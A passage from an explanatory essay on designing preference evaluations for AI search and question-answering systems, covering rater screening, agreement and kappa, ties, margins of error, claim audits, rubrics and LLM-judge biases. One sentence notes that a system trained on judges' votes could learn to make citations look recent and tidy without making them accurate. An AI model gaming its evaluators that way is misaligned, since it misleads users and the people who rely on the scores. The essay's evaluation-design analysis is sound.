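Every step that makes the answers look alike also makes them less like what a user would read. GopherCite's users would see a claim beside a quotation, and WebGPT's would see references, but raters in the Reddit comparisons saw neither format as users would. Links and layout are part of what the user gets, so a study of whether people would be better off asking the system than asking Reddit should show both answers unaltered, citations included, even though raters will often know which is which.

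Anyone claiming that a model explains things as well as a person does needs the disguised version, because a preference for numbered references isn't evidence about the quality of the explanation. The claim should then cover only the text that raters saw.

A designer with enough money can test the same pairs of answers both in their original form and with citations and formatting removed. Each version needs its own group of raters, since people who have seen an answer's sources can't forget them when they judge it without them. If the model wins 65% of the votes with the original answers and 52% with the stripped ones, citations and formatting account for about 13 percentage points, and the explanations are roughly equal. The designer still has to open the sources to find out whether those points came from citations that helped raters check the answer or from ones that merely looked impressive.

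## Who should judge, and how should their votes be counted?

A win rate depends on who votes as well as on what they read. DeepMind and OpenAI both screened their raters, partly by checking how often candidates agreed with the researchers.

### How the two teams chose raters

Menick and colleagues recruited GopherCite's raters on a crowdsourcing platform. Candidates had to live in the UK, speak English as their first language and have at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 candidates compared 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. The 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, both on which answers were plausible and supported and on which answer was better, joined a pool of "super raters". Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the training data.

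For the ELI5 tests, including the comparison with Reddit, the researchers used new raters from outside this pool and screened them with attention checks. Each rater judged four easy examples, then saw the correct judgements with explanations, so the checks also served as training. The researchers discarded data from anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% passed. If each example had two possible answers, someone guessing would pass 31% of the time, so a check this short lets some careless raters through.

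Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI used a smaller group, hiring 56 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge AI. Most had a degree. Each started with a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. To monitor agreement, the researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor.

Five of the contractors produced about half of all the data. If that holds for the comparisons alone, WebGPT's reward model was trained largely on the preferences of five people. Each would have made about 2,150 comparisons, which is roughly 360 hours of work at ten minutes per comparison.

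### What does screening remove?

The case for screening raters is that careless votes make real differences look smaller. If 20% of raters click at random, a system that attentive raters prefer 70% of the time will win only 66% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes also learns from many meaningless choices.

But testing whether raters agree with the researchers also removes careful people with different tastes. Ines and Paul, the two invented raters who disagreed about the kettle answers, read equally carefully and saw the same strengths and weaknesses. If the researchers share Ines's priorities, Paul may fail the test. The remaining raters will then agree more, partly because the test removed people who disagreed. High agreement in a screened pool is therefore weak evidence that the instructions are clear or that other readers would vote the same way.

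How much taste matters depends on the test questions. GopherCite's first screening round used short factual questions, which leave less room for disagreement than long explanations do. Whether a quotation gives the tilt of the Earth's axis is close to a matter of fact, but people often choose between two correct explanations by taste. A designer can get most of the benefit of screening by testing only on clear cases, such as an off-topic answer or a quotation that contradicts the claim.

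Twenty pairs is also a short test. If none are ties, a candidate needs to match the researchers on 17. Someone who would agree with them 75% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of doing that on any one of the judgements. Someone who would agree 90% of the time still has a 13% chance of failing. Some people therefore pass by luck, and the pool's agreement on later work will probably be lower than its entry scores suggest. Retesting the successful candidates on new pairs would show how much lower.

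GopherCite's 42.9% against Reddit answers came from raters outside the pool chosen for agreeing with its designers, so it doesn't just measure how well the system pleased that pool. The same is true of WebGPT's 69% against Reddit answers, but its 56% against human demonstrators is more open to the objection that it reflects the preferences of raters chosen for agreeing with the designers.

### Thirteen experts explain their votes

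Xu and colleagues chose raters for their knowledge of the subject. Thirty-five candidates from Upwork took part in a paid pilot with five questions each, and 13 qualified and agreed to continue. All had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it. They compared 140 pairs of answers, 20 in each of seven fields. In 75 pairs, one answer came from GPT-3 and the other was a highly upvoted Reddit answer. In the other 65, both answers came from Reddit, and one had more upvotes.

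The experts made 260 judgements and wrote a paragraph explaining each. Each judgement took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour.

The table gives their agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each choose the left answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of pairs, their kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

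| Field | Experts | Preferred the more upvoted of two Reddit answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% | |
| Law | 1 | 60% | |
| Technology | 1 | 40% | |

On average across the fields, experts preferred the more upvoted answer 62% of the time, so Reddit's votes are only a rough guide to what an expert would choose. The figures for single fields are very uncertain because each kappa is based on 20 pairs, and each percentage in the third column on ten, or five in history.

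Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the 50 expert explanations that the researchers analysed, compared with 6 of 50 from WebGPT's contractors. Xu and colleagues suggest that the contractors favoured short, specific answers partly because non-experts can judge those qualities more easily. This makes sense, because you need to know a subject to notice what an answer has left out.

But experts also tended to prefer the longer answer, choosing it 68% of the time. WebGPT's contractors chose it 57% of the time when both answers came from models, and 52% when one came from a person. The experts may have been rewarding completeness, which takes more words, but these figures don't show whether they preferred completeness or length itself.

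### Do experts judge citations better?

The best evidence for using experts comes from SciArena, whose voters are researchers. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort citations by whether they supported the answer, then estimated how each kind was associated with winning. The table compares their coefficients with those from the public votes on Search Arena.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
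|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In an even match on SciArena, a one-unit lead in supporting citations goes with a 54% chance of winning, and a one-unit lead in bad citations with a 46% chance. The public's votes showed no such penalty for irrelevant citations. (Hou and colleagues' negative coefficient for citation count on SciArena came from an analysis that also controlled for the variety of sources.)

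This suggests that researchers can tell good citations from bad ones, at least in their own fields. But expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the two sites generate answers differently and attract different questions. Zhao and colleagues also grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the penalty may come mostly from contradictions. A direct test would be to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

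Experts also cost more. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to rank research reports, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, so having two experts rank the reports for each of 200 questions would have cost about $10,000.

An expert may be the wrong person to judge whether an explanation is clear. A chemist already understands why starch crystals make bread stale, and may not notice that the answer never explains how the crystals make bread firm. If an answer is meant for beginners, it makes sense to ask experts whether it is accurate and complete, and beginners whether they can follow it.

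### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Several teams report how often their raters agreed. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three votes on each pair.

| Votes | Who agreed with whom | How ties counted | Agreement |
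|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Contractors with one another | Half credit if only one chose a tie | 73% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Contractors with researchers | Half credit if only one chose a tie | 74% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Experts in the same field | No tie option | About 80% |
| Search Arena, 2025 | Experts with the original users | Excluded | 68% |
| SciArena, 2025 | Researchers in closely related fields | Ties allowed | 82% |
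| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with one another | No tie option | 71% |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with one another | Disagreement if only one chose a tie | 55% |

The treatment of ties alone can change an agreement rate a lot, so these results don't show that SciArena has the best raters and Hwang and colleagues the worst. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They choose the same answer in 60 pairs and opposite answers in 16. They both call a tie in 4, and only one calls a tie in the other 20. Their agreement rate is 64% if a tie counts as a third choice, but 79% if every pair with a tie is dropped.

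| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A tie against a choice is a disagreement | (60 + 4) / 100 | 64% |
| A tie against a choice gets half credit | (60 + 4 + 10) / 100 | 74% |
| Leave out any pair with a tie | 60 / 76 | 79% |

The same votes produce figures that differ by 15 points. Search Arena left out ties, so its 68% would probably be lower under WebGPT's rule. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit raises their figure from 55.0% to 82.9%, but this can't be right as described. Even if every disagreement had involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

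Agreement between judges also depends on which answers are paired, and including many terrible answers can raise it. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at comparisons between a strong system and a weak one, their experts agreed 73% of the time. The same experts agreed only 55% of the time when comparing the two best systems. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult by filtering out reports with obvious errors and keeping the two best for each question.

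The two studies also compared different kinds of raters. WebGPT's contractors and researchers worked from the same long instructions, so it isn't surprising that the two groups agreed about as often as contractors did with one another. On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge other people's conversations. Only the user knew what they had wanted, so an expert could disagree with them simply by guessing wrong. The 68% also comes from just 100 conversations, which gives it a margin of error of about eight points either way at the 90% level, a range that includes WebGPT's 73%.

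Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their judgements are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), which tests how chatbots use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Raters can have high raw agreement and still agree little on the rare bad cases. A designer should publish the raw agreement, kappa and the full table of who chose what, so that others can recalculate agreement under their own rule.

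### Disagreement, error and taste

Two raters can disagree because one of them made a careless mistake, because one believes something false, or because they value different things. Xu and colleagues argue that when two experts choose different answers, this is "not a failure of one of the experts". That is often true, but an expert who overlooked the false claim that blood thinners break up clots would have made a mistake. The resulting disagreement would lower kappa just as a difference in taste would.

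Asking people to judge the same pairs again can measure slips. Zhao and colleagues had SciArena's researchers do this for some of their earlier pairs after at least two weeks. The researchers made the same choice 94% of the time, but agreed with a colleague only 82% of the time. Slips therefore account for only about a third of the disagreement between colleagues (6% of pairs out of 18%). The rest comes from stable differences in judgment, although slips may be undercounted if some people remembered their first vote.

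A stable difference can still be an error, since someone with a false belief will vote the same way every time. To look for errors, three of SciArena's creators reviewed a sample of votes from the public site. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they classed 74% as clearly reasonable, 17% as acceptable but open to argument, and 9% as wrong. However, only one person reviewed each vote, and "wrong" meant that most reviewers would probably disagree with the vote, so a well-founded minority opinion could be classed as wrong.

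Hwang and colleagues let experts reconsider 151 cases in which they had disagreed with a language model about whether part of a report was relevant. The expert saw the model's reason, if there was one, and could keep the original judgement, switch, or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their original judgement only about 15% to 17% of the time. Those who had written the question themselves, on a topic they knew intimately, tended to call the difference subjective, while those who had only picked a question in or near their field were more likely to switch.

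The same method could work between two people. After voting, each would see the other's explanation and choose to keep their vote, switch, or call the disagreement a matter of taste. A switch would suggest the first vote was a mistake. But it could also mean a confident colleague had talked the rater out of a correct judgement, so somebody should check a sample of the switches against the sources.

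Hwang and colleagues also found direct evidence that experts differ in taste. They compared each expert's overall ranking with the same expert's marks for particular qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. These two are real counterparts of Ines and Paul, and more training in the criteria would not necessarily make them agree.

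Agreement by topic fits this explanation too, since people have more to disagree about in choosing what to see in Florence than in working out what a statute requires. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

### When does a majority vote help?

A designer can collect several votes on each pair and use the majority's choice. Menick and colleagues used three super raters per item, or six people from the wider pool because they expected to discard some of them. If six people split three against three, the software picked the label with the lower number. When the question was whether an answer was both plausible and supported, that label was "no", which is suitably cautious. When raters choose between two systems, counting an even split as a tie is safer than letting the order of the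 labels decide.

Majority votes reduce the effect of slips, but only when each rater is more likely than not to notice the error. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of noticing a serious error, a majority of three will notice it 78% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, the majority will notice it 22% of the time, less often than a single rater would. In a panel of three non-experts, the two who miss an error can therefore outvote the one who notices it, and adding more non-experts makes the majority even less likely to notice it.

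A majority vote also changes what the win rate means. Suppose that on every question, 60% of people prefer system A's answer to system B's. Counting individual votes gives A a win rate of 60%. Taking the majority vote of three judges on each question raises it to 65%, and using five judges raises it to 68%. With a very large panel it would approach 100%, even though 40% of people still prefer B. Both methods are valid, but counting individual votes estimates how many readers prefer A's answers, while taking majorities estimates how many questions A would win in a ballot.

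Whether extra votes are worth the money depends on how the disagreement is distributed. In Lv and colleagues' data, any two experts agreed 71% of the time. At least two very different situations could produce that figure:

- Every pair of reports divides experts about 83 to 17. A majority of three then picks the more popular report 92% of the time, so the extra votes help a lot.
- Experts all agree on 43% of the pairs and are evenly divided on the other 57%. A majority vote on a divided pair is a coin toss, so the extra votes add nothing.

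Lv and colleagues treat 71% as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model could predict their majority votes. That is correct only in the second situation, because a perfect model could reach 92% in the first. Three votes per pair can't settle which situation is closer to the truth, since both would produce unanimous votes on 57% of pairs, close to the 58% the researchers observed. Six votes per pair could, because three-against-three splits would occur on about 6% of pairs in the first situation and 18% in the second. It would be worth collecting six votes on each of a few hundred pairs before deciding how many to buy for the rest.

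If the aim is only to estimate a win rate, and new questions cost little, it's better to spread the votes over more questions. One vote on each of 600 questions gives a more precise estimate than six votes on each of 100, because the result depends on which questions are chosen as well as on chance differences between raters. Some pairs still need several votes so that the designer can measure how often raters agree.

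### How precise is 42.9%?

GopherCite's 42.9% against Reddit came from 121 questions. A different 121 would have given a somewhat different figure, and the margin of error estimates how different. Menick and colleagues used the standard formula for a proportion:

margin = z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.645 for a 90% margin. Multiplying 0.429 by 0.571 gives 0.245. Dividing by 121 and taking the square root gives 0.045, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 35.5% to 50.3%. It barely includes 50%, so on this calculation we can't rule out that GopherCite's answers were as good as the Reddit answers.

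The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. To get a margin of three points, the team would have needed about 737 questions, six times as many as it had.

Readers also need to check which margin of error a paper reports. For the same GopherCite result, one standard error is 4.5 points, a 90% margin is 7.4 and a 95% margin is 8.8. Nakano and colleagues drew error bars of one standard error on WebGPT's charts, so their results can look more precise than GopherCite's even where they aren't.

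The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but often they aren't, because votes on the same question or by the same person tend to go the same way. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports with 80 human-judged pairs, accounts for repeated questions by drawing 10,000 new samples from the data, keeping everything about a question together. It takes the 95% interval from the spread of the results.

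When raters vote more than once, a rough correction is to multiply the squared margin of error by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of votes per rater and r is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. If ten people cast 100 votes each and r is only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. The 1,000 votes are then worth about 336 independent ones, and a 90% margin of 2.6 points grows to 4.5. A result from a small group of prolific raters, like WebGPT's, is therefore less certain than one from the same number of independent votes.

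### What ties do to the margin

Both founding teams counted a tie as half a win, so each comparison scores 1, 0.5 or 0. The formula above assumes only 1 or 0. Because a score of 0.5 is closer to the average, ties make the scores vary less, and the true margin of error is smaller than the formula gives.

The correction is simple. Let w be the share of wins and t the share of ties. The average score is p = w + t/2. The average of the squared scores is w + t/4, because 0.5 squared is 0.25, and this equals p − t/4. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

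variance = p − t/4 − p² = p × (1 − p) − t/4

Suppose 20% of GopherCite's comparisons were ties. It would then have won 32.9% and lost 47.1%, and counting each tie as half a win would still give 42.9%. The variance would fall from 0.245 to 0.195, and the 90% margin from 7.4 to 6.6 points. The interval would run from 36.3% to 49.5% and no longer include 50%. Any share of ties above about 8% would be enough to exclude it. Whether the result counts as a narrow loss or as too close to call therefore depends on the share of ties, which a win rate doesn't show.

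This is an argument for allowing ties. If raters have no preference but must choose, their choice is effectively random. The expected win rate stays at 42.9%, but the margin goes back up to 7.4 points. GopherCite told raters to try to find a reason to prefer one answer, which is useful if they find a real one but otherwise adds noise.

Too many ties can also be a problem, because some people use them much more than others. Among the expert aesthetic judges in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one never chose a tie and another chose one 25.7% of the time. Raters who chose more ties tended to agree less with the group's ranking, perhaps because they were ignoring real differences. A designer can check each rater's share of ties during the trial period and discuss a few examples with anyone far from the average.

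Counting a tie as half a win can also make very different results look alike. A system that wins 10 comparisons and ties 90 scores 55%, the same as one that wins 55 and loses 45, even though the first system never lost. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately adds only two numbers and lets readers calculate the correct margin themselves.

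## Which checks can be added to a preference vote?

Counting votes more carefully won't reveal a fault that no rater noticed. A system could win 60% of its comparisons even if a third of its citations led to pages that don't support its claims. A designer can look for such faults by changing what raters see or by collecting other evidence alongside the vote.

| Addition | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
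|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages beside each answer | Unsupported claims, quotations out of context | False claims that the source also makes | A few minutes per vote |
| Check of a sample of claims | How often each system's citations fail | Rare faults outside the sample | A few minutes per claim |
| Written rubric | Missing points and known errors, even if both answers share them | Anything its writers didn't foresee | Hours of expert time per question |
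| A case against each answer | Errors and one-sided evidence | Errors the critic doesn't find | More reading, and somebody to write the case |
| LLM judge without sources | Gaps in coverage, poor organisation | Bad citations that look normal | Very little |
| LLM judge with web access | False or unsupported claims | Claims that are hard to check online | Many searches per answer |

### What experts' overall votes leave out

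Hwang and colleagues tested how much an overall preference reveals about the separate qualities of a long research report. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model gives each report four scores. Coverage is the share of necessary points that the report includes, and relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. The other two are citation recall and citation precision.

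The average of the four scores agreed with experts' overall preferences on 51.6% of 600 pairs, close to the 55% agreement between experts. The relevance score alone agreed with the experts' preferences on only 34.5%. Either the model was bad at spotting irrelevant paragraphs or the experts gave relevance little weight when choosing, but we can't tell which from the overall votes.

The researchers therefore asked experts to judge each quality separately before ranking the reports. "Near" experts judged questions in or close to their field, while "deep" experts judged questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the model's score for each quality agreed with the experts' overall ranking and with their marks for that quality.

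| Model's score | Near experts: overall ranking | Near experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall ranking | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The model's coverage score looks useless when compared with the overall rankings, but fairly good when compared with the experts' marks for coverage. The result for citation precision was almost the same in both comparisons, perhaps because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the model. The samples are small (60 pairs for near experts and 75 for deep experts). Giving separate marks roughly doubled the time for each set of three reports, to 90 minutes.

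Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems but not for assessing single reports or single qualities. Even in ranking six systems, however, the experts and the model agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out Elicit, which the experts had ranked fifth and the model second. The researchers had put every report into the same format, which may have made Elicit's reports harder to read.

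### Put the source on the screen

Letting raters open the cited pages takes almost no setup, but few may open them unless the task requires it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at a source's address for only about a tenth of the answers that had citations. Requiring raters to open every page would solve that problem but could take hours for long reports.

A compromise is to show the relevant passage beside the claim. Hou and colleagues recommend such tools for people who collect preferences. The designer's software should pick the passage, because a system that picks its own can choose the most flattering one. The software should also include the heading and the sentences on either side. In the invented example about cracking knuckles, the heading "Common myths" would have shown the rater that the hospital was rejecting the claim.

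The display also needs to distinguish a page that doesn't support the claim from a page that wouldn't open. Automatic checks in *CompareDR* sometimes treated an inaccessible source as a reason to lower a report's score, and a hurried rater could make the same mistake.

Showing voters the source passage for every cited claim adds ten minutes to a comparison if each answer has ten cited claims and a passage takes 30 seconds to read. Showing three passages per answer adds three minutes, but then somebody has to choose the claims. A random choice is fair to both systems but may leave out the claim on which the whole answer depends.

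None of these studies gave the same pairs to raters with and without the source passages, so we don't know how many votes the passages would change. A designer can find out by showing the passages to a random half of the raters. The other half's votes would also show which answers people prefer when they read without the passages, as most users do.

### Check a sample of claims

Citations can also be checked separately from the vote, in a claim audit. People who don't know how the votes went open the sources for a sample of claims and record whether each source supports its claim. This keeps the audit results independent of the votes. WebGPT's contractors marked claims as part of the comparison itself, so the person who had just found a bad citation also cast the vote.

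Hwang and colleagues ran a small audit to see whether a language model could judge if cited sources support a claim. Fifteen researchers judged 80 claims, each shown with excerpts from its cited sources. The model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported the claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. When they disagreed about full support, the model was more lenient in 85% of cases. These figures imply that the share of claims judged fully supported was just over 20 percentage points higher for the model than for the researchers.

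The model's agreement with the human judges on full support rose from 69% to 75% when the researchers left out claims from Elicit, which the judges often found confusing. The model may therefore be more lenient with some systems than with others, which would make the comparison between them unfair. A team that relies on a model for its audit should have people check some claims from each system.

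The audit should report the number of citations as well as the share that hold up. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini's deep research system produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy. Gemini therefore gave about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with about 28 and 3 for Perplexity. A reader who plans to check every citation may prefer the longer list, but one who will copy a claim without checking it is safer with the shorter list.

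### Score each answer against a written rubric

A rubric is a list of things a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. Unlike a vote, it can show that both answers are bad. ResearchRubrics has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, with at least 20 per question. For each question, one expert wrote the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes.

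Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. An answer gets full credit for meeting a criterion and half credit for partly meeting it. Its score is the total credit divided by the sum of the positive weights. Here is an invented rubric for the earlier question about why bread goes stale faster in the fridge:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that the starch hardens | 5 |
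| Mentions that toasting softens the bread | 2 |
| Claims that dry air is the main cause | −4 |

The starch answer scores 7/7, or 100%, and the dry-air answer scores −4/7. An answer that explained the starch and mentioned toasting but blamed dry air for most of the effect would score 3/7, or 43%. A rater might have voted for this third answer because it seemed the most complete.

The best of the three systems that Sharma and colleagues tested earned 67.7% of the available credit. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were failures to combine information from several sources or to include things the question didn't explicitly request, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Raters who don't know the subject would probably miss many of these gaps.

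The main drawback is the time required. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per question. At that rate, 200 questions would take about 5,500 hours.

Language models can help write the criteria, but the results depend on how the designer uses them. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase experts' criteria, agreement between the LLM judge and people fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04. Hwang and colleagues had a model write rubrics by pooling points from several candidate lists. Experts ranked these rubrics above the alternative in 70% of comparisons, compared with 28% for rubrics written by people. These results are compatible because pooling can add points that one person would have missed, while rephrasing may only blur existing points. However, Hwang's experts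 judged how thorough and usable the rubrics were, not whether they led to more accurate scores.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a scheme without half credit, in which each criterion is either met or not met. Agreement between the LLM judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with these two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Much of that gap may come from having fewer labels. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so the judges would beat guessing by a similar amount either way. Half credit may be worth keeping if it helps the designer see which answers nearly met a criterion.

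A rubric doesn't replace a claim audit. Some criteria in ResearchRubrics concern citations, but the judge's only inputs in the scoring formula are the question, the answer and the criterion. Without the cited page, a judge can confirm that an answer cites a famous paper, but not that the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

### Rubrics, votes and source checks together

*CompareDR* combines several of these additions and uses a 2026 model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. It covers 40 research tasks with an average of 27.5 criteria each. Language models drafted the criteria, and people selected and revised them. The judge scores each report separately on some criteria, such as whether it covers a required topic, and compares two reports on others, such as the quality of their reasoning. If a claim seems likely to affect a judgement, a second model checks it against the cited source and then,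 if necessary, other web pages.

| Method | Agreement with 80 human preferences |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69 |
| Full method without feedback from the source checks | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 reading both reports and choosing | 67 |
| Direct comparisons only | 66 |
| Separate scores only | 62 |

The rubrics and source checks together gained two pairs over simply asking GPT-5.5 which report was better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The source checks did not change the total.

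The checks may still have been useful. One member of the project team supplied all 80 human preferences after receiving the task, definitions of the qualities and the two reports. If that person overlooked a bad citation, a judge that caught it would get no credit and might even lose a point. In one case, the checks found that a report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study of one technique as evidence about another. The judge lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3, which seems right whichever report the human preferred.

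Validating a source check by comparing it with votes has the same problem. *CompareDR*'s method agreed with the human reader on evidence in only 58.75% of pairs, less often than on any other quality, but either the method or the reader may have been wrong. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, found that LLM judges with expert guidance agreed with human evaluators on 84% of pairs, though this agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct. To test a source check, a designer needs claims that somebody has already compared with their sources.

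### Show the case against each answer

A rater who opens a one-sided source won't see what it leaves out. The rater could instead read a short objection to each answer, supported by a quotation. This is a simpler version of the debates that WebGPT and GopherCite proposed.

For the two invented answers about how long it takes to form a habit, the objection to the firm answer would be that Maltz described how patients got used to a new face and didn't study habits. The objection to the loose answer might be that its figures come from a single study. Both objections are true, but the first invalidates the firm answer, while the second only weakens the loose one. Nearly every answer is open to some objection, so just noting that both have one doesn't help a rater choose between them.

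The closest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, whose experts kept their original judgement in only about one case in six after seeing a language model's reasons for disagreeing. Nobody established whether their new judgements were better. There is reason for caution, because well-argued wrong answers misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

A designer who plans to show raters objections to each answer should first test this on a mix of sound answers and answers with planted errors. Suppose that without objections, raters notice 40% of the planted errors and wrongly reject 10% of the sound answers. If objections raise these figures to 70% and 15%, they are probably worth having. If they raise them to 70% and 40%, raters have mostly become more suspicious. The person or model writing the objections must not know which answers contain planted errors.

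### Ask a language model to vote

An LLM judge is the fastest check to run. It can compare every pair of answers in both orders within minutes, while the human comparisons described in *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) took about seven minutes each.

LFQA-E has 7,323 pairs of long answers in English and Chinese, each with an expert-approved reference answer. Judges could choose either answer or call a tie. A second group of people, all with doctorates, matched the original human verdicts 79.9% of the time on average. The best automatic method in the main results, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 60.9%, even with the reference answer available. Always choosing the longer answer scored 47.7%.

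The models were especially bad at recognising ties. When people had called a tie, the best model agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. This may not have improved much, since *CompareDR*'s method agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences overall but recognised none of the seven ties. A judge that almost never calls a tie will usually pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, so a slight preference for length or style can decide the result.

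Jahan and colleagues looked for such preferences in three older models. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. Given three answers to the same question, the models also sometimes preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This happened in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small spelling changes that left the text readable reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11%.

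Newer judges seem more consistent. In *CompareDR*, GPT-5.5 picked the opposite winner in about 6.5% of judgements when the two reports swapped places. After the researchers averaged both orders, only 0.3% of the sets of three reports they checked formed a cycle. Running every pair in both orders is cheap enough to do routinely, though a consistent judge can still be wrong about the sources.

### What a judge can't see

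The four open models that Hou and colleagues used as judges (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork) could not open the cited sources. On the SciArena votes, the models favoured varied sources more strongly than people did. A typical lead in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the models and by 1.8 with people. The smaller ResearchQA set doesn't show this gap, as the effect was 11.7 points for people and only two of the models had a significant preference, of 7.8 and 8.8 points. The models also penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list less strongly than people did.

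The researchers then changed the reference list, but not the text, of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and measured how much less often the judge preferred that answer.

| Change to the reference list | Drop in preference, across the four models |
|---|---|
| False years, or titles with their words shuffled | 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points |
| Web addresses swapped between titles | 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points |

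Swapping the addresses is arguably a more serious fault for a reader than a wrong year, because the links then lead to the wrong pages, whereas a link with the wrong year still works. The judges reacted far more to the faults visible in the list, and swapping addresses had no statistically significant effect for two of the four models.

The judges also penalized answers more for random wrong years in the past than for years in the future, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a future year is obviously wrong because no paper can come from the future. Perhaps the random years made the sources look out of date. A system trained on these judges' votes could learn to make its reference list look recent and tidy without making its citations more accurate.

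People who see only titles and links might react similarly, but Hou and colleagues didn't run the test on people. Doing so would be easy and would show whether raters notice faults in the citations or only in how the list looks.

### Give the judge a search engine

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave LLM judges tools for checking answers. For factual text, the judge split each answer into separate claims, rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, and searched the web for evidence. It then used the results to choose between the two answers.

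To test this, the researchers had a model write pairs of long factual answers. They then added errors to one answer in each pair, so the right choice was known in advance.

| Judge | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

Search helped the simple judge a lot, but a more detailed prompt helped almost as much. That prompt told the model, among other things, to write its own answer first and compare the others with it. A designer should therefore improve the prompt before paying for searches. Three non-expert human annotators were right 77% of the time when they chose a winner, and they called a tie on 18% of pairs.

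These are older models, and a newer one may have learned more of the facts in training or may search more effectively. Search should still help most with recent or obscure claims, which a model is less likely to have learned.

The test also measured whether claims were true, not whether the cited pages supported them. The judge looked for any evidence on the web, so it could confirm a true claim whose citation led to an irrelevant page. To check citations, the judge has to open the cited page first and record the result separately, as *CompareDR*'s source checks do. That takes a lot of computing. The recorded requests for scoring *CompareDR*'s 360 reports used about 688 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 1.9 million per report, and about a sixth of those tokens went to checking sources.

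Findeis and colleagues advise using LLM judges to complement human judgement rather than replace it. A judge could flag pairs where it finds a false claim in the answer people preferred, and a person could then recheck those pairs.

### A worked design

Suppose a team has to choose between two search systems, A and B, and can afford 200 comparisons. It could proceed as follows:

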